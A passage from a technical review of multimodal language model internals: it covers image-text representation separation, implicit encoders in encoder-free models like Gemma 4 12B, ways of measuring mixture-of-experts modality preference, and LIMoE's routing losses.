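where c is the centre of each group of vectors and σ² its variance. Their proof has two steps. First, if all embeddings come from one random distribution, the two centres move together as the vocabularies grow, and the expected gap approaches zero. Second, if every layer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit to how much it can stretch distances, the gap stays at zero through the network.

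The measurements on Chameleon and Emu3 contradict this conclusion, probably because the first assumption is wrong. It can hold for an embedding table before training. But words appear mostly among other words and image codes among other image codes, so training updates the two sets differently and does not necessarily keep their centres together. The second step can also fail, because a nonlinear layer can move the centres of two groups apart if the groups have the same centre but different shapes.

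The paper's experiments use DNA sequences and text, since DNA is already a string of symbols and needs no learned tokenizer. Adding DNA tokens to a language model's vocabulary worked better than attaching a DNA encoder. This result supports the design for DNA and text, but it doesn't show whether codes for photographs and words stay together.

### Testing the three proposed causes

Serra and colleagues suggest that low-level image codes, training from scratch, and having to generate images together produce the separation and the dependence on one token. Their definition of a native model includes all three, so comparing native models with others can't isolate the effect of each. Individual models allow a partial test.

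| Model | Images enter as | Training began with | Generates images | Image and text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | low-level codes | all modalities | yes | separate at every layer |
| VILA-U | text-aligned codes | language model | yes | partly mixed in late layers |
| Janus | encoder features | language model | yes, through another pathway | partly mixed in late layers |
| LLaVA, Pixtral | encoder features | language model | no | partly mixed in late layers |
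| LongCat-Next | text-aligned codes | language model | yes | interwoven in a plot, layer unknown |

There is good reason to suspect that image generation separates image and text vectors. Chameleon has one output layer that scores words and image codes together. Inside a picture, the last vector has to produce higher scores for image codes than for words, and inside a sentence it has to do the opposite. This alone would push the two kinds of vector apart near the output, and Emu3's falling cosine is consistent with that.

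But VILA-U also learns to predict image codes, and its vectors mix in late layers, so generating images isn't enough to keep the modalities apart. Janus is weaker evidence, because the images it reads go through a different pathway from the ones it generates. LongCat-Next also generates images, but through a separate output module, so words and image codes don't compete for probability in the same way. A shared output layer may therefore matter more than image generation, although none of these studies tests that.

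*LongCat-Next* also compared training on understanding alone, generation alone and an even mixture of both. Adjusted for the smaller amount of data per task, the mixture's loss was 0.006 higher on understanding and 0.02 lower on generation. The two tasks seem to conflict very little in that model, but losses don't show whether its image and text vectors stay apart.

The other two causes are confounded in this set. Every model that uses low-level codes was trained from scratch, and every model that uses text-aligned codes or encoder features began as a language model. VILA-U differs from Chameleon in both respects, so either could explain why its image and text vectors mix. Size is a less likely explanation, since Chameleon's image and text vectors are separate at both 7 and 34 billion parameters.

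Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, come closest to isolating the effect of the image codes. They trained two versions of the same tokenizer, one with an added loss that matches images to captions, and used each to extend the same Qwen3 language models with the same recipe. The added loss raised the reconstruction error score from 1.86 to 2.23, but it also strengthened the associations between image codes and object names and made the image and text tokens easier for the language model to predict together.

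This supports the idea that semantic codes bring images and words closer in content, but the study measured prediction losses and associations, not the distance between image and text vectors. The comparison in *LongCat-Next* is also a reason for caution. LongCat-Next and Qwen2.5-VL get their image features from the same kind of encoder, but in the paper's plot, images appear interwoven with text in one model and separate in the other. Semantic features alone are evidently not enough to produce the interwoven pattern.

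A useful starting point is *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which connects images to a frozen language model through an adapter. At the input, the average image vector and average text vector had a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity rose with depth, and half of the rise had occurred by layer 12. By the last layers, the two groups overlapped in part but remained largely separable. Layers trained only on text can therefore move image vectors closer to text vectors.

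That makes a text-only start a credible cause of the late mixing in LLaVA and similar models. But such a start doesn't guarantee much mixing, since Shukor and Cord found image and text vectors in separate cones at every depth of a frozen Vicuna model. That model took encoder features as input and produced only text, so the result might not carry over to models that use low-level image codes.

Telling the two causes apart requires a language model extended with low-level codes, or a model trained from scratch on semantic ones. Li and colleagues already trained a model of the first kind, a Qwen3-8B with Chameleon's tokenizer, to check their recipe. The recipe draws the new image embeddings at random with the same mean and covariance as the word embeddings, so the centres of the two groups start almost in the same place. If the groups still formed pure clusters after training, then a text-only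 start doesn't prevent separation, whereas mixed clusters would mean that low-level codes alone don't cause it.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends open text models with discrete image and audio tokens, following Chameleon and Emu3, but the released models can output only text. Comparing their late layers with those of a version that also predicts image codes could show how much of the separation between images and text comes from having to generate images.

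## Do models without an image encoder build one internally?

An encoder-free model passes image patches and words to the same transformer from the first layer, but its design doesn't force the two to interact there. The model could use its early layers to turn patches into something like an image encoder's output, and only then combine the result with the text. This would be late fusion inside an early-fusion design, with training determining the depth at which the two combine. Two studies from autumn 2026 looked for this encoder-like stage, both mainly in Gemma 4 12B, which has 48 layers.

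### Image content emerges with depth

In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) began by choosing 31 concepts that can be both seen and heard, such as a cow or a siren, and collecting 40 photographs and 40 sound clips of each. At every layer, they averaged each input's image or audio tokens and trained a linear probe to identify the concept from that average. Random guessing would be right 3% of the time.

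For photographs in Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. In two older encoder-free models, it rose from 23.5% to 92.6% (EVE) and from 9.7% to 91.3% (Fuyu). Qwen3-VL, an adapter model, started at 94.2% because its images had already passed through an encoder.

The researchers then used debiased CKA to compare these layers with those of DINOv2. The first layers of the encoder-free models best matched DINOv2's layers 0 to 2, and deeper layers matched later DINOv2 layers. In Qwen3-VL, the input to the language model already matched DINOv2's layer 19 best.

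These results show that the transformer does the visual processing, but any model that answers questions about raw pixels has to do it somewhere. An encoder also processes the image without using the text, and neither the probe nor CKA with DINOv2 tests whether the transformer does the same.

### Early layers can work without the other modalities

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* looks for an internal encoder in Gemma 4 12B and in Inkling-Small, a 42-layer mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters. Gemma's usual input format puts text before the image, so image tokens can attend to the text. The researchers ran 797 photographs with no caption, with the right caption and with captions of other photographs, then measured the similarity of the image vectors using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In Gemma, the similarity stayed close to 1 up to layer 12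 and then fell rapidly. In a test with 1,000 speech recordings and varying instructions and pictures, the similarity of the audio vectors also stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12.

CKA is a lenient test here because it is unaffected by any shift that is the same for all inputs, such as one caused by a fixed instruction. The researchers also averaged the image vectors over 60 wrong captions, which cancels much of what any one caption contributes.

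Their second experiment avoids these problems. It uses OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that each require both a picture and a sound. The researchers processed the question, the picture and the sound in separate runs up to a chosen layer, with padding in place of the missing tokens. They then joined the three sets of vectors and ran them through the remaining layers.

Accuracy stayed near its normal level (40.4% for Gemma and 43.8% for Inkling-Small) when the join came at layer 12 or earlier. With later joins, it fell to chance (25%) in Gemma and to about 37% in Inkling-Small. Gemma normally scores only 15 points above chance, so the test could miss a small loss from separate processing. But the drop in accuracy begins at the same layer as the fall in CKA, and together they are good evidence that the first quarter of Gemma works much like a set of separate encoders.

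In Inkling-Small, changing the text only slightly affected the image vectors, and changing the text or picture had little effect on the audio vectors before the last layer, even though joining the modalities late lowered the model's accuracy. The tokens that mark the boundaries between modalities changed sharply after layer 12. The paper concludes that Inkling-Small stores cross-modal context mainly in these tokens, which resembles the role of the end-of-image token in Chameleon. However, the evidence is only a comparison of vectors, not a knockout experiment.

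### Layer 12 or layer 23?

Ogata and Nakashima place the end of Gemma's internal encoder much later, near layer 23. They added strong random noise to the image tokens after one layer at a time and asked the model "Is this alive?" about 124 photographs. Noise at any layer up to 20 reduced accuracy to 64.5% or less, and always giving the more common answer would score 64.5%. Noise at layer 24 or later left accuracy above 95%. In Chameleon, accuracy recovered much earlier, between layers 8 and 11.

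Gemma can process the image without the text up to about layer 12. From about layer 23, it can answer without the image tokens because other tokens already hold the information it needs. Between those layers, information passes between modalities while the image vectors still improve, with probe performance peaking at layer 21.

Only the first boundary is good evidence of an encoder, because adapter models also have a depth after which short answers no longer need the image tokens, as Osaka and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL. The noise experiment tests only a one-word answer, and Ghosh and colleagues found that captions need the image for longer.

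Ogata and Nakashima also compared the directions in which image and text vectors vary. At each layer, they found the 20 main directions for each modality and computed

overlap = (1/20) Σ cos θ_j

where the θ_j are the principal angles between the two sets of directions. Identical sets score 1, and random sets in Gemma's space score about 0.06. In Gemma, image-text overlap rose from 0.06 at the input to 0.53 at layer 19, and then fell again. Audio overlapped much less with either, at about 0.15 on average. In Chameleon, image-text overlap never exceeded 0.09, which fits the separate clusters that Serra and colleagues found. The calculation subtracts each modality's average first, so Gemma's image and text vectors could share many directions at layer 19 and still form two distinct clusters.

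### How good is the internal encoder?

The early layers of Gemma make a mediocre general image encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* reports that vectors from layer 10, the best of the first 12 layers, averaged 58.4 on ten image tasks. The base-size versions of SigLIP2 and DINOv2 averaged 73.6 and 70.1. Layer 10 reached 53.7% at telling pet breeds apart, while both encoders exceeded 92%. This may be partly because Gemma hasn't finished processing the image by layer 10, since Ogata and Nakashima's probe improves until layer 21.

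Gemma's first 12 layers matched dedicated speech encoders at spotting keywords but were worse at transcription, with a word error rate of 9.6% compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large. As in those encoders, acoustic features peak first, at layer 3, followed by speech sounds at layer 8 and words at layer 9. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate these 12 layers on audio alone, one with about 7% of the layers' 2.73 billion parameters kept most of the performance. Encoding speech therefore seems to need only a small part of the layers' capacity, but the experiment doesn't show whether Gemma has particular weights dedicated to it.

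*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* describes how such a stage may develop. In its encoder-free models, the loss on image-text data fell slowly at first and then dropped suddenly. During that drop, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. The proposed explanation is that two improvements depend on each other. The loss covers only text tokens, so the processing of image patches improves only if text attends to them, but attending to them helps little until they carry useful information. A pretrained encoder avoids this problem because its output is informative from the start.

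### Does separate visual capacity help?

If an encoder-free model can develop its own encoder, a separate one might be unnecessary. Shukor and colleagues' study of 457 models supports this for dense transformers trained from scratch. They estimated training compute as

C_early = 6ND

C_late = 6(N_v D_v + ND)

where N is the number of parameters in the main transformer, D the number of tokens it processes, N_v the number of parameters in the image encoder and D_v the number of image tokens.

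They then fitted the lowest loss at each budget as a power of compute, C. The exponents were −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11% in both designs. The losses themselves were also close, which similar exponents alone would not guarantee, and early fusion was slightly ahead in small models. After fine-tuning at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, early fusion averaged 47.6 and late fusion 46.8 on five sets of questions about images.

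Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They point out that a standard encoder combines earlier training on images, parameters that only images use, and a position in the model before images and text are joined. To separate the effects of these, they trained every component from scratch on the same data sources and gave each design the same total compute, including any pretraining of the encoder. The table shows average scores on 16 visual question benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Every version except the plain encoder-free model has an extra 0.4 billion parameters.

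| Where the extra parameters are | Which tokens use them | All visual questions | Text in images and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | image | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| None (encoder-free) | – | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Wider and deeper transformer | all | 38.8 | 25.1 |
| Added branches, layers 1–8 | image | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Added branches, layers 1–8 | all | 42.3 | 30.8 |
| Added branches, layers 21–28 | image | 35.1 | 23.3 |

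The added branches are feed-forward networks that run beside the shared ones. Leaving out normalisation, a layer with such a branch computes

h′ = h + F(h) + m ΔF(h)

where F is the shared network, ΔF the added one, and m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens in the image-only versions. Image tokens still use all the shared weights, and attention still mixes the modalities.

With a larger budget, an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model scored 49.0, within the 47.2 to 49.3 range of four pretrained encoders, so pretraining the encoder was not necessary. The extra capacity can also come after the text joins, but it has to be early, and it works best when only images use it. In the encoder-free model, much of the transformation of image tokens happens in shared layers 4 to 13, while in the model with image-only branches, most of it happens in the first eight layers.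 The encoder-free model thus seems to build an internal encoder, but an inefficient one, because the same weights also have to process text.

Extra shared parameters can replace a dedicated image encoder, but they require more compute. When Brown and colleagues trained both models on the same number of tokens, rather than with the same compute, an encoder-free model with 0.8 billion extra shared parameters scored 44.4 and used about a third more compute than the encoder version, which scored 44.2. A small four-layer patch network similar to Inkling's also matched the encoder in one test, although it received sharper images than the encoder.

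*NaViL* (2025) likewise found that, with limited training data, a visual encoder combined with mixture of experts clearly beat a plain transformer. Enlarging the encoder helped only up to a point.

### What the encoder contributes

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measure how much a model's predictions depend on the picture. They compute the loss on the same text three times: with the real image, with its 32-by-32-pixel patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The differences give two quantities:

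global information = L_grey − L_shuffled

layout information = L_shuffled − L_real

Shuffling our dog photograph would preserve the colours of fur and sand but break up the dog's outline. Shuffling a scanned page would destroy the order of the letters, so reading depends on layout information.

A 323-million-parameter language model was trained on 40 billion tokens, once with a linear patch layer and once with a frozen, pretrained SigLIP2 encoder. On document images, the loss was 1.52 without the encoder and 0.92 with it. When the patches were shuffled, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.58 without the encoder and 1.62 with it, so the encoder's advantage on documents comes almost entirely from layout information. The real image raised accuracy on digits in the answers from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, but by only about 2 to 3 percentage points without the encoder.

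In a model without an image encoder, the loss on documents fell by 0.83 between 1 billion and 40 billion tokens, but replacing the picture with grey never raised it by more than 0.11. Most of the improvement came from predicting the text better without using the picture. A falling loss on image-text data is therefore weak evidence that a model has developed an internal encoder.

### Why the comparisons disagree

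| Study | Encoder used for comparison | Main measure | Result without an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | trained from scratch | loss averaged over captions, mixed documents and plain text | equal or slightly better |
| *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* | pretrained, then updated | loss on text that accompanies images | worse, but improving faster |
| Ge and colleagues | pretrained and frozen | change in loss when the image changes | worse, mainly on layout |
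| Brown and colleagues | from scratch and pretrained | visual question benchmarks | worse |

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Shukor and colleagues average three losses, so an encoder that lowers the caption loss by 0.06 and leaves the other two unchanged lowers their average by only 0.02. Brown and colleagues found that the encoder's advantage in their models appeared in the caption loss but not in the three-way average. Some visual tests don't show it either. Brown and colleagues' encoder-free model scored 79.5% at choosing the right caption over a slightly altered one, and the version with an encoder scored 78.9%.

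Averaging can't explain Shukor and colleagues' results after fine-tuning, though. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, early fusion scored 28.1 and late fusion 25.8. Brown and colleagues suspect that the late-fusion encoder learned too slowly, because Shukor and colleagues gave it at most a tenth of the main learning rate. That would hurt late fusion on every measure. But the fine-tuning result comes from one pair of models, and the two studies used different fine-tuning data, so the cause is uncertain.

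Pretraining the encoder made a large difference in Ge and colleagues' experiments but little in Brown and colleagues', probably because the two groups trained their models for different lengths of time. When Ge and colleagues tried an encoder with random starting weights, it extracted no more from images than a linear layer did. But they trained it for only 8 billion tokens, whereas the smallest budget in Brown and colleagues' main comparisons was equivalent to 56 billion. An encoder trained from scratch may need longer to catch up with a pretrained one. Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images that the full models later used, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from an encoder like SigLIP2, which was trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

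How compute is counted matters most for the prediction in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* At 10²¹ operations, the largest budget measured, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute as models with an encoder to reach the same loss. But their loss fell faster as compute increased, so the fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 10²². However, Brown and colleagues found a clear gap at 2.9 × 10²² operations.

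The two budgets aren't directly comparable because the first counts only the main transformer's compute on image-text data, while Brown and colleagues count all training compute. Only about 30% of their data had images, so their largest budget corresponds to roughly 9 × 10²¹ on the first scale. They also trained on far more tokens per parameter than is optimal, and at five times the optimal number the predicted crossing moves to 1.2 × 10²². The predicted crossing comes latest for captions, screenshots and text in images, and Brown and colleagues found the largest gap on text in images and charts. Their results therefore don't refute the prediction, but they provide no evidence that the crossing has happened on visual questions.

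Neither count in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* includes the encoder's own pretraining. SigLIP2 has 400 million parameters and, by Brown and colleagues' estimate, processed about 10 trillion image tokens. The 6ND rule therefore puts its pretraining at 2.4 × 10²² operations, four times the predicted crossing point. Whether to include that compute depends on whether a developer can download the encoder for free. Brown and colleagues' encoder trained from scratch needs no separate pretraining and still beats encoder-free models, so including the compute doesn't settle the comparison in favour of encoder-free models.

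Results from large released models suggest that the gap shrinks with enough training. On the same documents, Ge and colleagues measured layout information at 0.65 to 0.82 in recent models with encoders and at 0.53 to 0.76 in the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B. Mono-InternVL, which they also count as encoder-free, reached 0.72, but it has separate weights for images inside its transformer, which makes it closer to Brown and colleagues' image-only branches than to a fully shared model. Within the Gemma 4 family, the 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, scored 0.20 higher than the 12B when both used about the same number of image tokens.

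Developers have not settled on one design. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as an encoder-free model, but Brown and colleagues note that its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

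## How is an expert's preference for a modality measured?

In a mixture-of-experts layer, researchers can record which experts process each modality's tokens, without the pruning or circuit analysis that a dense model requires. But the same record can give very different preference scores depending on how researchers count.

### Image share and the specialisation score

The most direct measure is the share of an expert's tokens that come from images. An expert that processes 900 image tokens and 100 text tokens has an image share of 0.9. Shukor and colleagues turn these shares into a specialisation score for the whole layer:

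score = (1/N) Σ [1 − H(p_i)]

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where N is the number of experts, p_i is the image share of expert i and H is the binary entropy. An expert that receives only one modality scores 1. A 90/10 split scores 0.53 and a 50/50 split scores 0. The score doesn't show which modality an expert prefers, since 10/90 also gives 0.53.

A more serious problem is that when the data contain more tokens of one modality than of the other, experts score above zero even if the router ignores modality. In Shukor and colleagues' models, an image takes up 256 tokens, so with a 64-token caption, it supplies 80% of the tokens. A router that ignores modality then sends every expert the same 80/20 mixture, and every expert scores 0.28. For the dog photograph with its seven-token caption, the image supplies 97% of the tokens, and every expert would score 0.82.

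The size of this error depends on the data used for the measurement. Shukor and colleagues' default training mixture has 1.19 image tokens for every text token, so a router that ignores modality would score only about 0.005 on it. On captioned images alone, the error could be large. But it is the same at every layer, so changes in the score across one model's layers can still be informative.

### A worked example

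Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. It receives 800 image tokens and 200 text tokens, and each expert processes 250 tokens.

| Expert | Image tokens | Text tokens | Image share | Score | Balanced image share | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 225 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| D | 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Layer average | | | | 0.40 | | 0.15 |

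Expert D has the strongest preference of the four. It receives 62.5% of all text tokens and 15.6% of all image tokens, so a text token is four times as likely as an image token to go there. By the raw score, however, D has no preference, and A, B and C are specialised.

Balanced sampling corrects this by giving both modalities equal weight. It takes the same number of tokens from each or, equivalently, replaces the counts with rates:

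balanced share = r_image / (r_image + r_text)

where r is the fraction of a modality's tokens that go to the expert. For D this is 0.156 / (0.156 + 0.625) = 0.20. If the router ignored modality, both rates would be 0.25 for every expert, every balanced share would be 0.5 and the layer would score 0, as it should.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) balanced its data in this way, with 3,840 image patches and as many text tokens. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token, so each expert is selected 480 times on average. Chance alone would move a typical expert's share by only about two percentage points. The subject matter was less well matched, since the patches came from sources such as flower photographs and tissue slides, while the text included legal questions and school mathematics.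 Some of the apparent preference for a modality may therefore be a preference for a topic.

Mutual information corrects for the mixture without resampling. It measures how much knowing the chosen expert reduces uncertainty about a token's modality:

I = H(p) − Σ w_i H(p_i)

where p is the image share of all tokens and w_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i. In the example, H(0.8) is 0.722 bits. The average entropy within the experts is (3 × 0.469 + 1) / 4 = 0.602 bits, which leaves 0.120 bits. For a router that ignores modality, the result is 0.722 − 0.722 = 0. When all experts are equally busy, mutual information is simply the raw score minus the score of such a router, here 0.398 − 0.278.

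Mutual information is zero when the choice of expert is independent of modality, but its maximum depends on the data. It can't exceed H(p), so a perfect split would reach only 0.722 bits in this example. Dividing by H(p) gives the homogeneity score that Serra and colleagues used, with experts in place of clusters. The example layer scores 0.17.

Small samples also inflate these measures. With balanced data and a router that ignores modality, an expert that receives only four tokens still scores 0.22 on average, and the layer's score gives it as much weight as one that receives thousands. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, dealt with the same problem in text-only models by comparing each expert with a simulated one that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's overall mixture.

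### Thresholds, frequencies and distances

Some studies count "image experts" and "text experts" by setting a cut-off on the share. The counts are easy to understand but can change abruptly with the cut-off. After balancing, the example layer has three image experts at a cut-off of 0.65 and none at 0.7. Without balancing, a cut-off of 0.75 would label every expert an image expert even if the router ignored modality. A histogram of the shares needs no cut-off, and Marsili and colleagues also use Hartigan's dip test to check whether the histogram has more than one peak.

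*Seeing but Not Thinking* identifies visual experts by the difference in activation frequency:

ΔΦ_i = Φ_i(image) − Φ_i(text)

where Φ_i is the fraction of tokens for which expert i is among the top k. The token mixture doesn't affect this measure, because each frequency uses only one modality's tokens. The study also controls for content by comparing written instructions with pictures of the same instructions, although its visual experts may therefore be experts in pictures of text. It counts an expert as visual if the difference exceeds 0.2, because a cut-off of 0.3 left too few. In the example, A, B and C each have a difference of 0.16 and D has −0.47, so by this rule the layer has no visual experts.

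Routing divergence compares the two modalities' use of the whole layer. If P is the distribution of image tokens over the experts and Q is that of text tokens, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

where H is now the entropy over experts. It is 0 if both modalities use the experts equally and 1 bit if they share none. The example layer scores 0.175 bits, which is exactly the mutual information it would have with equal numbers of image and text tokens. Some studies report the square root instead, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.42 for the same layer.

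*Seeing but Not Thinking* calculates the divergence between the text and image versions of each problem, then averages over problems. Comparing two versions of the same problem matches the content closely but leaves few tokens per comparison. With 16 experts, one expert per token and 100 tokens per version, two samples from the same distribution would differ by about 0.05 bits on average.

The Gini coefficient measures something else, namely how unevenly a layer uses its experts:

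G = Σ_i Σ_j |q_i − q_j| / (2N Σ_i q_i)

where q_i is the average router probability of expert i. If we put token shares in place of probabilities, the example layer has a Gini coefficient of 0, because all four experts are equally busy, even though they differ in what they receive. A layer that sends nearly everything to one expert has a high coefficient and may not separate modalities at all. *Seeing but Not Thinking* interprets higher values in deeper layers as growing specialisation, but the coefficient alone can't support that.

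### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

The number of experts affects how strongly each one can prefer a modality. If an expert used only for images merged with one used equally often but only for text, the merged expert would score 0. A model with a few large experts can therefore score lower than one with many small experts, even if both divide the work similarly. Marsili and colleagues suggest this may be why modality preferences are weaker in Kimi-VL, which has 64 experts per layer, than in two models with 128.

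Some versions of mutual information also depend on the number of experts, because they divide it by the average of the modality entropy and the expert entropy. The expert entropy grows with the number of experts, so on balanced data a perfect split scores 0.5 with 8 equally used experts but only 0.25 with 128.

The number of experts selected per token also affects the mutual information. Suppose a token's first expert depends entirely on its modality, but the other seven are independent of it. Counting all eight selections gives a mutual information of 0.125 bits. With only the first expert selected, it would be 1 bit.

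Weighting selections by router probability instead of counting them can change the result again. For example, 100 text tokens might select an expert as their first choice, each with a weight of 0.35, while 100 image tokens select it as a lower-ranked choice, each with a weight of 0.08. The expert has no preference by count, but its image share by weight is 19%, for a score of 0.31. Marsili and colleagues found that text tokens concentrate more of their weight on their top expert than image tokens do, so the difference matters in practice.

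Shared experts process every token, so studies usually leave them out. But they may take over work that both modalities need, which would leave the routed experts looking more specialised. The three models in *Seeing but Not Thinking* differ in all these respects:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts used per token | Shared experts | Average activation frequency | Most experts that can exceed a frequency of 0.3 |
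|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 64 | 6 | 2 | 9.4% | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% | 26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1 | 1 | 6.3% | 3 |

The last two columns follow from the others. In Llama 4 Scout, half of the experts that process each token are shared, so a score for the routed experts covers only the other half.

Load balancing also limits the scores. In the four-expert example, text supplies 20% of the tokens but each expert must take 25%, so at least one expert has to process both modalities. The arrangement that best separates the modalities reaches 0.54 bits instead of 0.72. Balancing within small batches limits specialisation further. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking*, the early model OpenMoE balanced within small batches, whereas Qwen3 balances over the whole training batch and Kimi-VL adjusts biases instead.

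Correcting for these differences is difficult. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far expert use in text-only models departs from uniform. They divided the counts by the average activation frequency, k/N, to remove the influence of model size, but then rescaled each layer's values to sum to 1, which cancels the correction. On medical text, Qwen3-235B scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. The maximum score is the logarithm of N/k, about 2.8 for Qwen3 and 3.5 for DeepSeek-R1, so a lower maximum can't explain DeepSeek-R1's lower score. The gap could come from the way the models balance their experts or from a real difference in organisation, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

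### Routing is not function

Even a perfect measure of routing would show only which tokens an expert receives. An expert that receives only image patches might compute something specifically visual, such as the direction of an edge. It might instead do something general, such as strengthening whatever a token's vector already represents, and a text expert might do the same for words.

The router could separate the modalities without any such division of labour. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that routers are linear maps, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. In the earlier example, the dog patch was 3u + s and the word "dog" was 3v + s, where u and v mark the modality and s is the shared meaning. If an expert's router weights point along u, the patch scores 3 for that expert and the word scores 0. The two tokens go to different experts because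 their modality markers differ, whatever the experts compute.

Selection doesn't guarantee much computation either, because a selected expert can output a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution to the residual stream as

g_i(x) ‖E_i(x)‖

the length of its output times its router weight. Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, compared ways of choosing which experts to delete from multimodal embedding models. Some methods used only the router's choices and others used the experts' outputs. They found that a score based on this same product generally performed better.

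Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, directly examined what experts respond to. They trained small image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, in which a router sends each whole image to two experts. Based on which images the router sent them, the experts divided mainly into those for living things and those for objects. They then bypassed the router, ran every image through every expert and recorded the length of each expert's output.

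On a broad set of photographs, one expert responded to grainy, finely detailed textures, although it had seemed to specialise in deer on a narrower set. To describe the experts more systematically, Tangtartharakul and Storrs used 1,854 images with ratings on 66 properties derived from human judgements. In a four-expert model, being related to animals best predicted whether the router favoured one expert. Having a fine-grained pattern best predicted a large output from that same expert, and being related to animals ranked third. Router scores and output lengths were not linearly related for any expert.

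This is good evidence that routing can misdescribe an expert, but the alternative has limits too. The 66 properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in router scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation in output length. A long output also isn't necessarily an informative one, and forcing images through an expert tests it on inputs it rarely saw in training. The networks processed only images, so the study doesn't show whether routing is equally misleading for experts that receive mostly image tokens in a language model.

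Researchers can test whether a model depends on an expert by removing that expert and measuring the drop in accuracy. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Removing the expert that received most of the "+7" tokens lowered accuracy on "+7" by 38 percentage points and on "+1" by 6. The normalised mutual information between the chosen expert and the operation averaged 0.28 over five training runs (standard deviation 0.20), compared with 0.0008 for random routing.

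The same test is less informative for modality, because removing an expert that receives only image tokens will mainly harm image processing no matter what the expert computes. Forced rerouting is a better test of whether experts are interchangeable. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) replaces the router's choices with random ones in one layer at a time and measures the loss of performance. Performance fell to some extent at every layer, which shows that the experts differ, but not that they differ by modality. A test for modality would send image tokens to other image experts in one run and to text experts in another. Only the additional loss in the second run would be evidence of specifically visual computation.

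A large change in routing may also have little effect on the model's answers. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), modifying an emotion-recognition model raised the effective number of experts per input from 1.88 to 3.25, but accuracy did not change significantly.

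## Do experts split by modality in models trained on both from the start?

In a model trained from scratch on images and text, any split of experts by modality must develop during joint training, because no experts come from a finished language model. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) described the first large example. LIMoE learns by matching images to captions, as CLIP does, but it processes both with one transformer. Each modality has its own linear layer at the input and another at the output. Everything in between is shared, including the routers, which receive no modality label.

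In LIMoE, an image's tokens never attend to its caption's tokens. The two interact only by competing for space in the experts, each of which can process at most a fixed number of tokens per batch. The model drops any tokens over that limit, which means the expert adds nothing to their vectors.

### Why ordinary balancing failed

In the version that Mustafa and colleagues used for most tests, an image supplies 196 tokens and a caption 16. Each expert layer has 32 experts, with one active per token, so each expert receives an average of 6.6 tokens per image-caption pair. If all 16 caption tokens go to the same expert and its capacity equals that average, the model drops nearly 60% of the caption.

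This barely changes the usual balancing losses, because text makes up only 7.5% of the tokens. Mustafa and colleagues report that a router could bring one such loss to within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens evenly across the experts and dropping every text token.

Experts came to favour one modality under these losses, but the router kept changing which experts served which modality. The model matched only 17.5% of ImageNet photographs to the correct class name, compared with 49.8% for a dense model. The imbalance between image and text tokens wasn't the only problem, because even with 16 tokens of each, accuracy was 26.8% with the usual losses and 40.7% with the losses that Mustafa and colleagues designed to replace them.

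Those new losses apply to each modality separately:

local loss = (1/n) Σ H(p_i)

global loss = max(0, τ − H(p̄))

Here p_i is the router's probability distribution over experts for token i, p̄ is the average of these distributions over the n tokens of one modality, H is entropy (with natural logarithms) and τ is a threshold. The local loss pushes the router to choose one expert confidently for each token. Applied to text alone, it stopped the switching but caused the router to send all text tokens to a single expert. The global loss counteracts this by adding a penalty when the router spreads a modality's tokens over too few experts. With τ = ln 9, the penalty is 2.2 if all the text goes to one expert and 1.1 if it is split evenly among three. The penalty is zero once the entropy of p̄ is at least that of an even split among nine experts. With both losses, accuracy rose to 56.9%.

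### How the losses set the number of text experts

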